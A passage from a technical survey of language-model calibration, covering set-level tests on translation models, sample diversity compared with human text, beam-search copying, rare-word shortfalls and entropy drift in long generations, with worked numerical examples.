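| An answer is right (SQuAD, general text) | 6.2 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| An answer is right (emrQA, clinical text) | 6.1 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| An answer is right (MADE, health records) | 20.1 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
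| Model and forecaster trained on emrQA, tested on MADE | 18.7 | 15.2 | 12.7 |

(ECE is in percent.)

The 35.1% for tagging probably comes more from the choice of score than from the model. The rescaling starts from a length-normalized probability, which is in effect an average per tag, and the raw figure seems to use the same score. Suppose a perfectly calibrated tagger gives each of 20 tags a probability of 0.975. The average is then 0.975, but the whole sentence is right only 0.975^20 = 60% of the time, which leaves a gap of 37 points. Jagannatha and Yu's tagger also got about 60% of sentences right.

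The prediction's rank was essential to the forecaster's calibration. The training data included second and third choices to provide more examples of correct outputs, and these often have nearly the same score as the first choice but are right much less often. For names in news stories, leaving out the rank raised ECE from 2.0% to 17.1%.

The forecaster's main weakness, shown in the last row of the table, was overconfidence when the questions stayed the same but the text came from a different source. Retraining it on data from the new source removed most of the overconfidence but made its forecasts less sharp, and such data often isn't available.

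### Why exact totals are out of reach

Nguyen and O'Connor could compute their tag probabilities exactly because each tag in their models depends directly only on its neighbors. The forward-backward algorithm can therefore keep one running total for all the partial sequences that end in "noun" at the tenth word, since the tags before that word don't directly affect the tags after it. For 20 words and 47 tags, the algorithm takes on the order of 20 × 47² ≈ 44,000 steps, although there are about 3 × 10^33 possible sequences.

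A translation model or a chatbot conditions on every earlier token. Two partial outputs that both end in "cat" can have quite different continuations, so an exact calculation has to follow them separately. Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, estimate that finding the exact probability of a token K steps ahead means following about V^(K−1) partial outputs, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 40,000 tokens and K = 10, that is about 3 × 10^41 partial outputs.

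No efficient algorithm is likely to remove this obstacle in general. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, consider the total probability of all outputs with exactly L tokens. They construct a model that starts by writing m random bits, which set the m variables of a logical formula to true or false. If these values satisfy the formula, the model stops. Otherwise, it writes one more token and then stops. The probability that it stops right after the m bits is therefore the number of satisfying settings divided by 2^m. An efficient way to compute this probability exactly would also count the solutions of any such formula, and no efficient method for that is known.

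Even the probability of one exact sentence is a sum of this kind, because the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that adding up the probabilities of all these splits is as hard as the counting problem.

These results concern exact answers in the worst case. To estimate how often a real model writes exactly 20 tokens, a tester can draw 10,000 outputs and count, with a standard error of at most 0.005. Rare events are harder to estimate this way because most samples miss them, so Boyd and colleagues use importance sampling. Suppose the event is that the first comma comes at position four. The sampler forbids commas for three steps and then forces one, recording the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step. If these totals are 0.90, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, the sample counts as their product, about 0.15.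 The average of these products over many samples estimates the probability of the event.

Another approach is to list likely outputs with beam search and add up their probabilities. This gives only a lower bound, since the list omits some outputs. The bound can fall far below the true value, as *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (2024) found with GPT-2 on questions about the next four tokens. For the same computing budget, the median error was 82% of the reference value with beam search and 13% with importance sampling.

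Outputs missing from the list matter only if the event includes them. A tester can avoid this problem by defining the event as the set of outputs on the list.

### The set-level condition

Let S be any set of outputs. If the model's distribution is the same as that of the data, then

$$P_{\text{data}}(y\in S)=\sum_{s\in S}P_{\text{data}}(s)=\sum_{s\in S}P_{\text{model}}(s)=P_{\text{model}}(S)$$

The left side is the rate at which real outputs fall in S, and the right side is the model's total probability for S. The model is perfect if and only if the two are equal for every S, including sets with a single member. A real test covers only some sets, so a model can pass it and still assign wrong probabilities to others.

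In translation, each source sentence x needs its own set S(x), and there is usually only one human translation to compare it with. That is enough if the tester pools sentences for which the model gives its set about the same total:

$$P\bigl(y\in S(x)\mid P_{\text{model}}(S(x)\mid x)=q\bigr)=q$$

This is Kuleshov and Liang's definition with one event per input and the model as its own forecaster. The event could also be that the output has a particular meaning, as in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests on whole answers. But nobody can list every wording of an answer.

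The derivation assumes that the tester chooses S without looking at the real output. If the tester adds the human translation to every list that lacks it, all the lists will contain it, whatever total probability the model gives them. The same mistake can be harder to notice. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (2023) adds up the probabilities of the true next word and every word at least as likely. This set always contains the true word, so comparing its total with how often it contains that word would be meaningless. The paper uses the totals only to choose a cutoff, then builds sets from the most likely words up to that cutoff, without reference to the true word.

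The set may depend on the source sentence and on the model. Choosing the outputs with the highest model probabilities makes the test stricter in one respect. If the probabilities contain random errors, outputs whose probabilities are too high are more likely to be included, so overconfidence should show up as sets that contain the human translation less often than their total probability predicts.

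### Two hundred translations per sentence

Ott and colleagues ran this test on their English–French model, whose token probabilities they also describe as well calibrated. They used 26,000 validation sentences held out from the training data, as well as a standard test set of news text. For each source sentence, the procedure was:

1. Run beam search with a beam of 200 and take the 200 outputs as S.
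2. Add up the model's probabilities for them.
3. Record whether the human translation is one of the 200, word for word.
4. Sort the sentences by their totals and divide them into ten bins of equal size, following Nguyen and O'Connor.
5. In each bin, compare the average total with the share of sentences whose human translation was on the list.

If a bin contains 2,600 sentences with totals near 0.35, for example, about 910 of the human translations should be on their lists.

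An equally good translation that differs from the human one counts as a miss here. This is correct because the forecast is about which translation a human wrote, not which translations are acceptable. Scoring this way also avoids the problem with matching tokens by edit rate, which makes even a perfect model look overconfident.

On the validation set, the 200 outputs held 22.4% of the model's probability on average, but the totals varied widely. In the top bin, mostly made up of very short sentences, the list held nearly all the probability. In the bottom bin, the list never included the human translation. Ott and colleagues plotted the other nine bins and found that, on both the validation and the test set, the totals closely matched how often the list included the human translation. A match at 22.4% overall means that beam search found the exact human translation for roughly 5,800 of the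 26,000 validation sentences.

They give no calibration error for this test, but we can estimate how large a gap chance would produce. Each validation bin has about 2,600 sentences, so at an observed rate of 0.5 the standard error is √(0.25/2,600), or about 0.01. Chance could easily explain a gap of 0.02, but not one of 0.05. The news test set has only about 3,000 sentences, or 300 per bin, which raises the standard error to 0.03. It is a less precise check but a more independent one, since the validation sentences come from the same sources as the training data.

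The bottom bin is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report the model's average total probability there. With no hits in 2,600 sentences, the true rate is very likely below about 0.1%, so the model is calibrated in this bin only if that average was also that small.

### Errors that leave the totals unchanged

A set's total probability can be right while the probability of each member is wrong. If S contains two translations that humans choose 80% and 20% of the time, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 passes the test. Testing the first translation alone would reveal the error. A list of 200 outputs allows many more such errors, but a beam of 5 covered 14.6% of the model's probability, about two thirds of what the beam of 200 covered. The test therefore mainly checks the combined probability of a few leading translations.

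Errors can also cancel between sentences in the same bin. If a bin has an average total of 0.30 and equal numbers of parliamentary and news sentences, the model passes even if human translations are on the list for 50% of the parliamentary sentences and 10% of the news sentences. Ott and colleagues could have checked for this by plotting different kinds of text separately.

The largest gap in the test is the probability outside the lists, which averaged 77.6%. The test checks the size of this remainder, because it is 1 minus the total on the list. But it doesn't check which outputs the remainder goes to, so a model could have passed even if it assigned all of it to gibberish.

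Longer lists would not help much, since even 10,000 random samples covered only 24.9% of the English–French model's probability. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) report in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* that poor searching is not the main reason the lists cover so little probability. They compared beam search lists of 100 outputs with the 100 most probable outputs, which they found by exact search where that was feasible. In all but one of their systems, the two lists differed in total probability by less than 0.001. The probability is spread over a vast number of translations, and for English–German the spread was wider for sentences that human translators translated in more varied ways.

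The test would cover much more of the distribution in a task with fewer acceptable outputs. When Stahlberg and colleagues trained the same type of network to correct grammar, it put an average of 40% of its probability on its single best output. On one of their two grammar test sets, ten outputs held more than half of the probability for about three quarters of the sentences. In translation, testers have to draw samples from the model and compare them with what people write to find out where the remaining probability goes.

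## Comparing a model's samples with the data

Beam-search lists leave out most of a translation model's probability, but random samples come from all of it. If the model's distribution matches the data, then any statistic f of an output must have the same average in both:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}[f(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{model}}[f(y)]$$

The statistic f could be the number of words or how often "the" appears. If f is 1 for outputs in some set and 0 for all others, the equation reduces to the set-level condition. A difference between the samples and the data that is too large to be chance shows that the model doesn't fit the data. A match is much weaker evidence that it does fit, since a translation model could produce gibberish with the right average length.

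The outputs have to be random samples. Beam search looks for likely outputs, so its results would differ from human text even if the model were perfect.

### Word frequencies and replaced words

Ott and colleagues counted words in 300,000 French training sentences, in their model's samples and in its beam-search output. The samples matched human word frequencies except for very rare words. Beam search used common words too often and rare words too seldom.

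They then created a case where they knew the right answer. They chose ten words that each occurred between 3,000 and 7,000 times in the training translations, and randomly replaced every occurrence with one of two substitutes. At a replacement rate of 0.7, for example, the first substitute replaced 70% of the occurrences. Samples from a model trained on the altered text closely matched the replacement rate, whatever it was. Beam search greatly overused the more common substitute, as one would expect, because it compares 0.7 with 0.3 and keeps the larger.

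These tests clear the model of a fault that really belongs to beam search, but even the frequency-only model would pass them.

### Whole and partial copies

Ott and colleagues ran a harder test on whole sentences. They took English–German training data with no copied sentences and replaced a chosen fraction of the translations with the English source. A well-fitted model should then copy the source at the same rate.

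At low copying rates, the samples contained too few exact copies. Many other samples were partial copies, which share at least half of their words with the source, although the training data had none. Exact and partial copies together came to about the right total. The model had learned how often to copy but assigned some of that probability to partial copies.

Small errors at each token can cause this. Suppose a model starts copying 5% of the time, as it should, but gives each of the next 20 source tokens a probability of 0.97 instead of 1. Then only about 54% of the copies stay exact (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54), and the rate of exact copies falls from 5% to 2.7%.

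At high rates, the model produced too many exact copies. The combined rate includes exact copies, so it must also have been too high. Leakage therefore explains only the results at low rates.

### How much two translations overlap

Statistics can also compare two outputs for the same source sentence. Ott and colleagues hired ten translators for each of 500 test sentences and calculated the average BLEU between two human translations. They did the same for two random samples from the model. (Kumar and Sarawagi's expected BLEU, by contrast, scores the system's chosen translation against samples.)

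| | Two human translations | Two model samples |
|---|---|---|
| English–French | 44.5 | 28.6 |
| English–German | 32.1 | 24.2 |

The samples have less in common with each other than human translations do. Comparing the English–French outputs with the ten human references suggests why:

| | Beam of 5 | Beam of 200 | 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU of the most likely output against its closest reference | 70.2 | 61.0 | 64.1 |
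| Average BLEU of all outputs against their closest references | 65.7 | 56.4 | 39.1 |
| References that are closest to at least one output | 1.9 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

The samples cover more of the human translations than the beam lists do, but many samples resemble none of the ten human references. A typical sample scores 39.1 against the closest of the ten references. This is lower than the 44.5 that two human translations score against each other, even though those two are not chosen for being close.

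The model did much better on a sentence about the President cutting off a speaker, which appears 798 times in the training data with 36 different translations. Its probabilities closely matched the frequencies of those translations. This is about the easiest case possible, because the model had trained on all 798 examples.

Ott and colleagues conclude from the copying and overlap results that the model spreads its probability over too many outputs. They suspect that neural networks are too smooth to favor one exact sentence without also favoring similar ones, but they didn't test this.

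A model can pass the set-level test and still spread its probability too widely. Suppose a beam list should contain 22% of human translations and the model gives it 22%. The other 78% of human translations are good alternatives, but the model gives only 48% to good alternatives and 30% to clumsy ones. The model passes the test, but two of its samples will overlap less than two human translations do. The good translations that the model underestimates must therefore be mostly outside the lists, unless errors within the lists cancel.

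The low overlap may also come from differences between the training data and the references. The model learned from parliamentary records and web pages, including bad translations, while the references were news articles translated by professionals. A model could match its training data perfectly and still differ from the references. Copied sentences alone can't account for the gap. If 2% of samples were copies, about 4% of pairs would include one, which would lower the English–French average only from 44.5 to about 42.7. Other bad training data and the change of subject could matter more.

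Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, avoided this problem by testing models on 6,000 sentence pairs held out from the training data. They trained models without label smoothing to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali. The samples matched human translations fairly well in length, word counts, counts of adjacent word pairs, and counts of ordered word pairs that need not be adjacent. Beam-search output was usually too short and matched the other statistics worst. Eikema and Aziz didn't measure the overlap between samples, so they didn't retest the strongest evidence for excess spread. Their models spread probability far more widely on text from outside the training data, which supports the idea that the change of subject explains part of the gap.

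*What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite problem in a later model, an OPUS-MT Transformer tested on the same 500 English–German sentences and references. Its samples varied much less than the human translations in wording, grammar and meaning. Ten translators rendered "reacted cautiously" in six ways, while all ten samples used "vorsichtig reagiert". For some sentences, the samples were practically identical. This lack of variety is as puzzling as the near-identical samples from Kumar and Sarawagi's Transformer, because both models were trained with label smoothing, which should make samples more varied.

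Giulianelli and colleagues also found that a dialogue model and a story-writing model produced too much variety. When someone in a conversation said they had to take a business call, people replied with variations on "Sure, go ahead", but the model wrote long and sometimes incoherent statements. Some of the extra variety came from missing information. One prompt asked all writers to set their stories in the same world, and they could read each other's contributions, but the model couldn't.

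### Why wide beams find copies

The copying experiments also explain much of why wide beams make translations worse. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of the pairs in Ott and colleagues' original training sets were whole or partial copies. In the English–French model's output, copies rose from 2.6% with greedy decoding to 3.5% with a beam of 20.

The model gives the first word of a copy a low probability, about equal to the rate of copying in the training data. After three copied tokens, further copying is almost certain under the model. If the first three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.6 and 0.8 and the rest are close to 1, the whole copy has a probability of about 0.005. A good translation with 20 tokens at 0.7 each has a probability of only 0.0008. Greedy decoding never finds this copy because the first token is not the most probable choice, but a wide beam keeps that token long enough for the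 copy to become more probable than the translation.

In the experiment with added copies, a copy rate of 1% reduced BLEU by 3.3 points with a beam of 20. At 10%, BLEU fell by more than half for every method except greedy decoding.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can give its highest probability to a bad translation. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) points out that if 1% of training translations are copies of the source, and a sentence has more than 100 equally likely good translations, a perfect model gives the copy the highest probability. If a model also spreads probability too widely, each good translation gets even less, which makes the problem worse.

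When Ott and colleagues trained on a small set without copies, BLEU improved as the beam grew. On the full data, filtering out poor sentence pairs and rejecting outputs that overlapped too much with the source together raised BLEU by 0.5. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found a similar problem in a multilingual model, where wider beams produced more output in the wrong language. When the model should have translated French into German but wrote French, its output was nearly a copy of the source, with an average BLEU of 85.3 against it.

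### Languages with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, replaced English with a language whose probabilities they could calculate. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output, sampled at a temperature of 0.85, as the language. The true probability of a sentence in this language is the probability the model assigns it at that temperature.

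They trained new models on a million sentences of this language and tested them on 500,000 others. For each sentence x, the error is

$$\text{error}(x)=\log P_{\text{model}}(x)-\log P_{\text{true}}(x)$$

so a negative value means that the model underestimates the sentence. GPT-2 models of different sizes and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) all underestimated most of the test sentences, and the error was larger for rarer ones.

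An imperfect model must, on average, underestimate the probability of sentences drawn from the true distribution. The average error is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, so it is negative unless the two are identical. The informative results are how large the errors were, which sentences they affected and where the missing probability went.

LeBrun and colleagues show the errors only in plots, but their perplexities give a rough lower bound on the size of the errors. A medium GPT-2 trained from scratch on a million sentences had a perplexity of 25.4 on the language. One pretrained on ordinary text before training on the same sentences reached 20.9, so a perfect model would have scored about that or lower. The difference is about 0.2 nats per token, so the first model's probability for a typical 20-token sentence was too low by a factor of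 at least 50. After training on 30 million sentences, the model trained from scratch had a perplexity of 21.6, which still implies a factor of at least 2.

More data helped a great deal, but the improvement leveled off before the error disappeared. A medium GPT-2 reached almost exactly the right probabilities on its training sentences after about five passes over them, but its errors on new sentences remained. Repeated training may also explain why the results looked so good on Ott and colleagues' sentence with 798 translations. Rare sentences tend to be long, so errors adding up over more tokens explain part of the pattern, but the errors on long sentences were larger than this alone would produce.

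To find the missing probability, LeBrun and colleagues edited each test sentence up to 30 times in succession by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, which produced 15 million sequences. The model overestimated the probability of heavily edited sequences, even when it underestimated the probability of unedited sentences that were equally rare in the true language. It also overestimated the probability of random strings of tokens.

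This shows the direction of the error but not how much total probability the damaged sequences received. A model could make each of them a thousand times too likely and still almost never generate one. Sampling from the new model and scoring those samples with the first model would have shown how often the new model produces bad sentences.

The experiment casts doubt on smoothness as the only cause of excess spread. A medium GPT-2 generated the language, so another medium GPT-2 could in principle represent it exactly, but after training on 30 million sentences it still spread its probability too widely. Learning from limited data seems enough to cause the problem. The models also did worse on languages generated at lower temperatures, which give less probability to unusual sentences.

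### Assistants that vary too little

Post-trained language models usually show the reverse error, and their samples vary too little. *CogGym* (2026) gave models and people the same cognitive tasks and sampled each model repeatedly at temperature 1. GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much as people's, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. When Zhao and colleagues asked models for human heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the answers had standard deviations of only about 1 to 6 cm. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 67 linguistic features and found that the models' text varied less than human text in four of five types of writing and speech, and more in the fifth, British conversation.

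The human figures include differences between people, so low variety is a clear misfit in a model meant to imitate a population. It may be deliberate in an assistant, because developers train assistants to have one consistent voice.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions at writing the next human message in a conversation. It uses MAUVE, a metric that groups similar texts into clusters and measures how closely the human and generated texts match in their proportions across the clusters. On three collections of conversations, base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match, and post-trained models scored considerably lower.

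The base models' samples also overlapped less with each other. Kang and colleagues count this as better, but they don't report how much human replies to the same message overlap, so the lower overlap could mean a closer match to human replies or too much spread. Ott and colleagues' translation model would have done well on this measure because its samples were too spread out.

A model can also be too concentrated and too spread out at once. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 language models, partly on tasks with a known list of equally good answers, such as naming a random US state or writing random digits. The models gave too much probability to a few valid answers and too little to the others, while many invalid tokens each had a small probability. Raising the temperature takes probability from the most likely answers, but much of it goes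 to the invalid tokens.

For US states, Llama 3.1 8B ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones. When the researchers kept only as many top tokens at each step as there were valid ones and chose the best temperature, the model produced only valid states, all about equally often. The ordinary cutoff rules did worse because they use the probabilities to estimate where the valid tokens end.

### The missing rare words

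Newer models also do poorly on rare words. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) compared human and generated text in nine datasets, eight of which consisted of human documents and rewrites by language models. In all nine, word frequencies among rare words fell more steeply in the generated text than in the human text.

Yang and Pan (2026), in *GRAFT*, reported a more extreme case in ELF, a continuous diffusion language model. Such a model doesn't write one token after another. It starts with random numbers at every position, refines them all together over about 32 steps, and turns them into words only at the end. Yang and Pan generated 1,000 texts with the largest version, which has 652 million parameters, and compared them with human web text:

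| How common the word is in English | Share in ELF | Share in human text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 per million words | 21.02% | 20.38% | 1.03 |
| 100 to 10,000 per million | 48.13% | 46.20% | 1.04 |
| 10 to 100 per million | 22.64% | 21.27% | 1.06 |
| 1 to 10 per million | 5.82% | 8.12% | 0.72 |
| 0.1 to 1 per million | 0.80% | 2.51% | 0.32 |
| Under 0.1 per million | 0.26% | 0.86% | 0.30 |
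| Not in the dictionary | 1.35% | 0.66% | 2.05 |

A test of common words alone would find almost nothing wrong. ELF seems to have replaced some of the missing rare words with invented ones, such as "Neyll" as the name of a Barcelona president. The shortfall is more striking because the human texts came from ELF's training data, which the model should imitate best.

Yang and Pan trace the problem to averaging. While a position could still become either a rare word or a common one, each step moves it towards an average of the two, which tends to end up as the common word. They tested this by adding noise to human text and having the smallest ELF model remove it. The model lost 7% of the rare words when their strongest competitor had little probability, and 92% when the competitor had the most.

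Ordinary models avoid this by drawing an actual word at each step, but their results still depend on the decoding rule used to draw it. When only that rule changed, a GPT-2 model's share of rare words ranged from zero to 1.27 times the human share.

The usual quality checks did not detect the shortfall. One of them measures the text's perplexity under GPT-2, where lower is better, but avoiding rare words also lowers it. For the smallest ELF model, perplexity fell from 44.5 to 19.0 when the number of steps rose from 16 to 64, while repeated four-word phrases became 12 times as common.

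Yang and Pan's remedy, GRAFT, finds rare words that are about to be replaced by common ones, holds them in place and generates the text again. On three sizes of ELF and a similar model called LangFlow, it raised the share of rare words from 0.42–0.77 times the human level to 0.82–1.10 times. Because GRAFT inserts rare words directly, this match is little evidence about the rest of the distribution. Strings that aren't in the dictionary still made up 2.6% to 3.8% of the repaired text, compared with 1.1% of human text under the same counting rule.

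## How uncertainty drifts in long generations

Surprise is another statistic that testers can compare between a model's samples and human text, and they can follow it token by token as a text grows. A model's average surprise at its own text is its entropy, and its average surprise at human text is its log loss. The model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{model}}\bigl[-\log P_{\text{model}}(y)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{human}}\bigl[-\log P_{\text{model}}(y)\bigr]$$

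Both sides use the model's probabilities, so a tester needs only samples from the model and human continuations of the same prompts. Researchers usually divide both sides by the number of tokens.

Suppose a model always gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1. Its entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If A makes up 90% of human text, the log loss is also 0.33. If A makes up only 80%, the log loss rises to 0.54, above the entropy, so the model is overconfident. If A makes up 95%, the log loss falls to 0.22, below the entropy, so the model is underconfident.

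Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, derive this condition by weakening ordinary calibration. They drop the grouping of equal forecasts, as in the looser test that the rain forecaster passed earlier, and compare average log loss instead of average accuracy. The condition requires only that two averages be equal, so errors can offset each other. Suppose a model's log loss on human text averages 3 nats per token. The model passes even if it repeats itself on half of its prompts, with an entropy of 1, and writes gibberish on the other half, with an entropy of 5. The frequency-only model passes too. A stricter version would group prompts by the model's entropy and compare the averages within each group, but Cao and colleagues tested only the simple one.

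### The first measurements

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, introduced the test. They started four models on passages of real text, sampled more than 500 continuations, and measured the entropy of the 700th word. They reported the results as perplexities, which give the number of equally likely words that would be just as hard to predict:

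| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on own text, word 700 | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| Larger LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | Web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

All four models were more uncertain about their own text than about human text. GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity on human text and the largest gap in uncertainty. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's validation data, so Braverman and colleagues used a handful of New York Times articles as its human text. They say the log loss on these articles was comparable to the published figure.

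The entropy started close to the log loss and then climbed as the generated text grew longer. Tests on human-written prefixes can't detect this drift.

### How a tiny error can grow

Braverman and colleagues also proved a limit on how far entropy and log loss can diverge. If a model's log loss exceeds that of a perfect model by ε nats per token, the excess over T tokens is εT, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of texts and the model's. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any quantity between 0 and B differs between two distributions by at most B times the square root of twice their divergence.

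Here the quantity is the surprise of a whole text. To keep it from being infinite, the proof first mixes a small share of uniformly random text into the model's distribution. With a vocabulary of M tokens, the surprise is then at most T log M + log(1/ε). Dividing by T gives the bound per token:

$$\bigl|\text{log loss}-\text{entropy}\bigr|\le\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\,\Bigl(\log M+\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\Bigr)$$

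With ε = 0.001 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the gap can be at most 1.7 nats for a text of 10 tokens. For 1,000 tokens the bound is 15 nats, which is uninformative because the entropy of a token can't exceed log 50,000 ≈ 10.8 nats.

Braverman and colleagues describe a model that comes close to the worst case the bound allows. It writes perfectly, except that at each step it has a 1 in T chance of switching permanently to random tokens. With T = 1,000, its log loss on human text is at most about 0.001 nats per token higher than a perfect model's. A correction to the top token reduced the loss of the largest Pythia model, one of the well-calibrated models described earlier, by roughly the same amount. Yet 63% of the switching model's 1,000-token texts end in gibberish. If normal text has an entropy of 3 nats per token and random tokens have 10.8, the average entropy at the last token is 0.37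 × 3 + 0.63 × 10.8, or about 7.9 nats.

### Larger models drift too

Cao and colleagues tested 19 base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models had to continue Wikipedia articles (WikiText), stories from an online writing forum (WritingPrompts) and solutions to programming problems (CodeContests). Each model received the first 128 tokens of a human text, along with the story prompt or programming problem if there was one. The researchers used 5,000 examples per dataset and let the models generate up to 1,024 tokens.

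As the text went on, log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly on human text, but entropy rose on the models' own text. Larger models drifted about as fast as smaller ones on articles and stories, but more slowly on code.

The samples came from the full models, but Cao and colleagues scored them with versions compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which could affect the size of the gaps. The "entropy" is therefore one model's log loss on text from a slightly different model, which should make it a little higher. Compression should also raise the log loss on human text, so much of the effect on the gaps probably cancels.

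The samples also show how entropy relates to quality. The researchers sorted excerpts by Qwen2.5 14B into 32 groups by entropy and printed a few from the lowest, middle and highest groups. The lowest group included a numbered list of invented tropical storms and what looks like a copied encyclopedia entry on an episode of *The Office*. Excerpts with an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token read like ordinary articles, with some factual nonsense. Excerpts between 4.9 and 7.6 nats were incoherent, and one consisted of fragments of code and symbols. MAUVE, the metric that compares clusters of human and generated text, also fell at both extremes.

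### Tokens seen only once

To predict how drift should change with scale, Cao and colleagues analyze a simple model. It trains on m tokens drawn at random from a power law, in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. It then generates text by drawing from those tokens. If it draws one that appeared only once in training, it derails, and the entropy of every later token is higher by a fixed amount C.

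Let q be the share of the training text made up of tokens that appear once. This is also the chance of derailing at each step. While qt is small, about a fraction qt of texts have derailed by step t, so

$$\text{entropy at step }t\approx H_0+q\,t\,C$$

where H₀ is the entropy of normal text. If q is 0.001 and derailed text has 4 extra nats of entropy, the average at token 100 is about 0.4 nats too high.

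More training data reduces q, because rare tokens appear a second time. But it also brings in even rarer tokens that appear once. For a very large vocabulary, the two effects combine to give

$$q\propto m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

With α = 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, and eight times as much data halves the drift. With α = 1.11, it is −0.10, and halving the drift takes about a thousand times as much data. (A similar count of facts seen only once gives a well-known lower bound on hallucination.)

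Real language models have seen nearly every token in their vocabularies many times, so the argument can't apply to them literally. Cao and colleagues suggest that concepts and situations follow the same kind of power law, and that a model derails when it brings up one it met only once. This is plausible, but they don't test it directly. Instead, they compare the predicted exponents with the slopes they get from plotting calibration error against model size:

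| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent | Fitted: Pythia, Llama 2 | Fitted: Llama 3, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | +0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

With an exponent of −0.10, cutting the calibration error to a tenth would take 10^10 times as much data, which no developer can get.

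The fitted exponents for the newer families are a little more encouraging. The largest Qwen2.5 model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, so its error would be about half as large at an exponent of −0.13 and less than a fifth as large at −0.35. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because their training ended with cleaner and less varied text, but most developers don't publish those details.

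The match between theory and data is weaker evidence than the table suggests, for three reasons:

- The theory is about the amount of data, while the fits are about model size. Cao and colleagues assume that the two grow together, but the models within a family often train on the same data. The Pythia models all did.
- The predicted exponent for Wikipedia would mean that more data makes drift worse. However, the formula assumes an unlimited vocabulary, and with α below 1 the probabilities over such a vocabulary can't add up to 1. The formula doesn't apply there.
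- The two text datasets have nearly the same α, so the comparison comes down to text against code, which differ in many other ways.

Cao and colleagues agree that more datasets are needed to establish the relationship. The finding that drift on text shrinks slowly, if at all, doesn't depend on the theory.

### What a lower temperature costs

AI assistants write long, coherent answers, so something must limit the drift. Cao and colleagues examined two possible explanations, lower temperature and instruction tuning. Temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced entropy but raised log loss on human text. The temperature that brought the calibration error to zero was similar for models of different sizes.

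A result from Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, helps explain the cost. With β for 1 divided by the temperature, they show that

$$\frac{d\,(\text{log loss})}{d\beta}=\frac{1}{\beta}\bigl(\text{log loss}-\text{entropy}\bigr)$$

where both quantities are averages over the same inputs, which for a language model are human prefixes. At the temperature with the lowest log loss, the left side is zero, so entropy and log loss are equal. Base models gain almost nothing from corrections to their probabilities on ordinary text, so their best temperature should be close to 1. The drift therefore arises on prefixes that the model wrote itself. Lowering the temperature offsets it there, but makes the probabilities on human prefixes too extreme.

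The model with tokens A and B shows how lowering the temperature can reduce entropy but raise log loss. If A makes up 90% of human text, the model's probability of 0.9 for A is right. A temperature of 0.8 changes it to 0.94, which lowers entropy from 0.33 to 0.23 and raises log loss from 0.325 to 0.337. The rise is small, but the model now gives too little probability to B, which people write 10% of the time. Cao and colleagues treat log loss as a measure of diversity because a low log loss requires some probability for everything people write.

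Instruction tuning had the same two effects in most of the models. In the largest, entropy ended up below log loss, which fits the earlier evidence that samples from post-trained models vary too little. Tuning seemed to increase Llama 3's calibration error instead. Cao and colleagues suspect an unresolved problem with the tokenizer configuration, since others have also had trouble with Llama 3.

### Temperature for whole outputs

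In theory, a different kind of temperature avoids the trade-off. Instead of sharpening the probabilities of each token, we can sharpen the probabilities of complete outputs:

$$P_\alpha(y)=\frac{P(y)^{1+\alpha}}{\sum_{y'}P(y')^{1+\alpha}}$$

This α is a fitted parameter, unrelated to the power law. Setting it to 1 squares every probability, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5.

The two kinds of temperature can give quite different results. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that A has two equally likely continuations while B has only one.

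| | A, then first continuation | A, then second continuation | B | First token is A | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.089 |
| Squared by token | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.097 |
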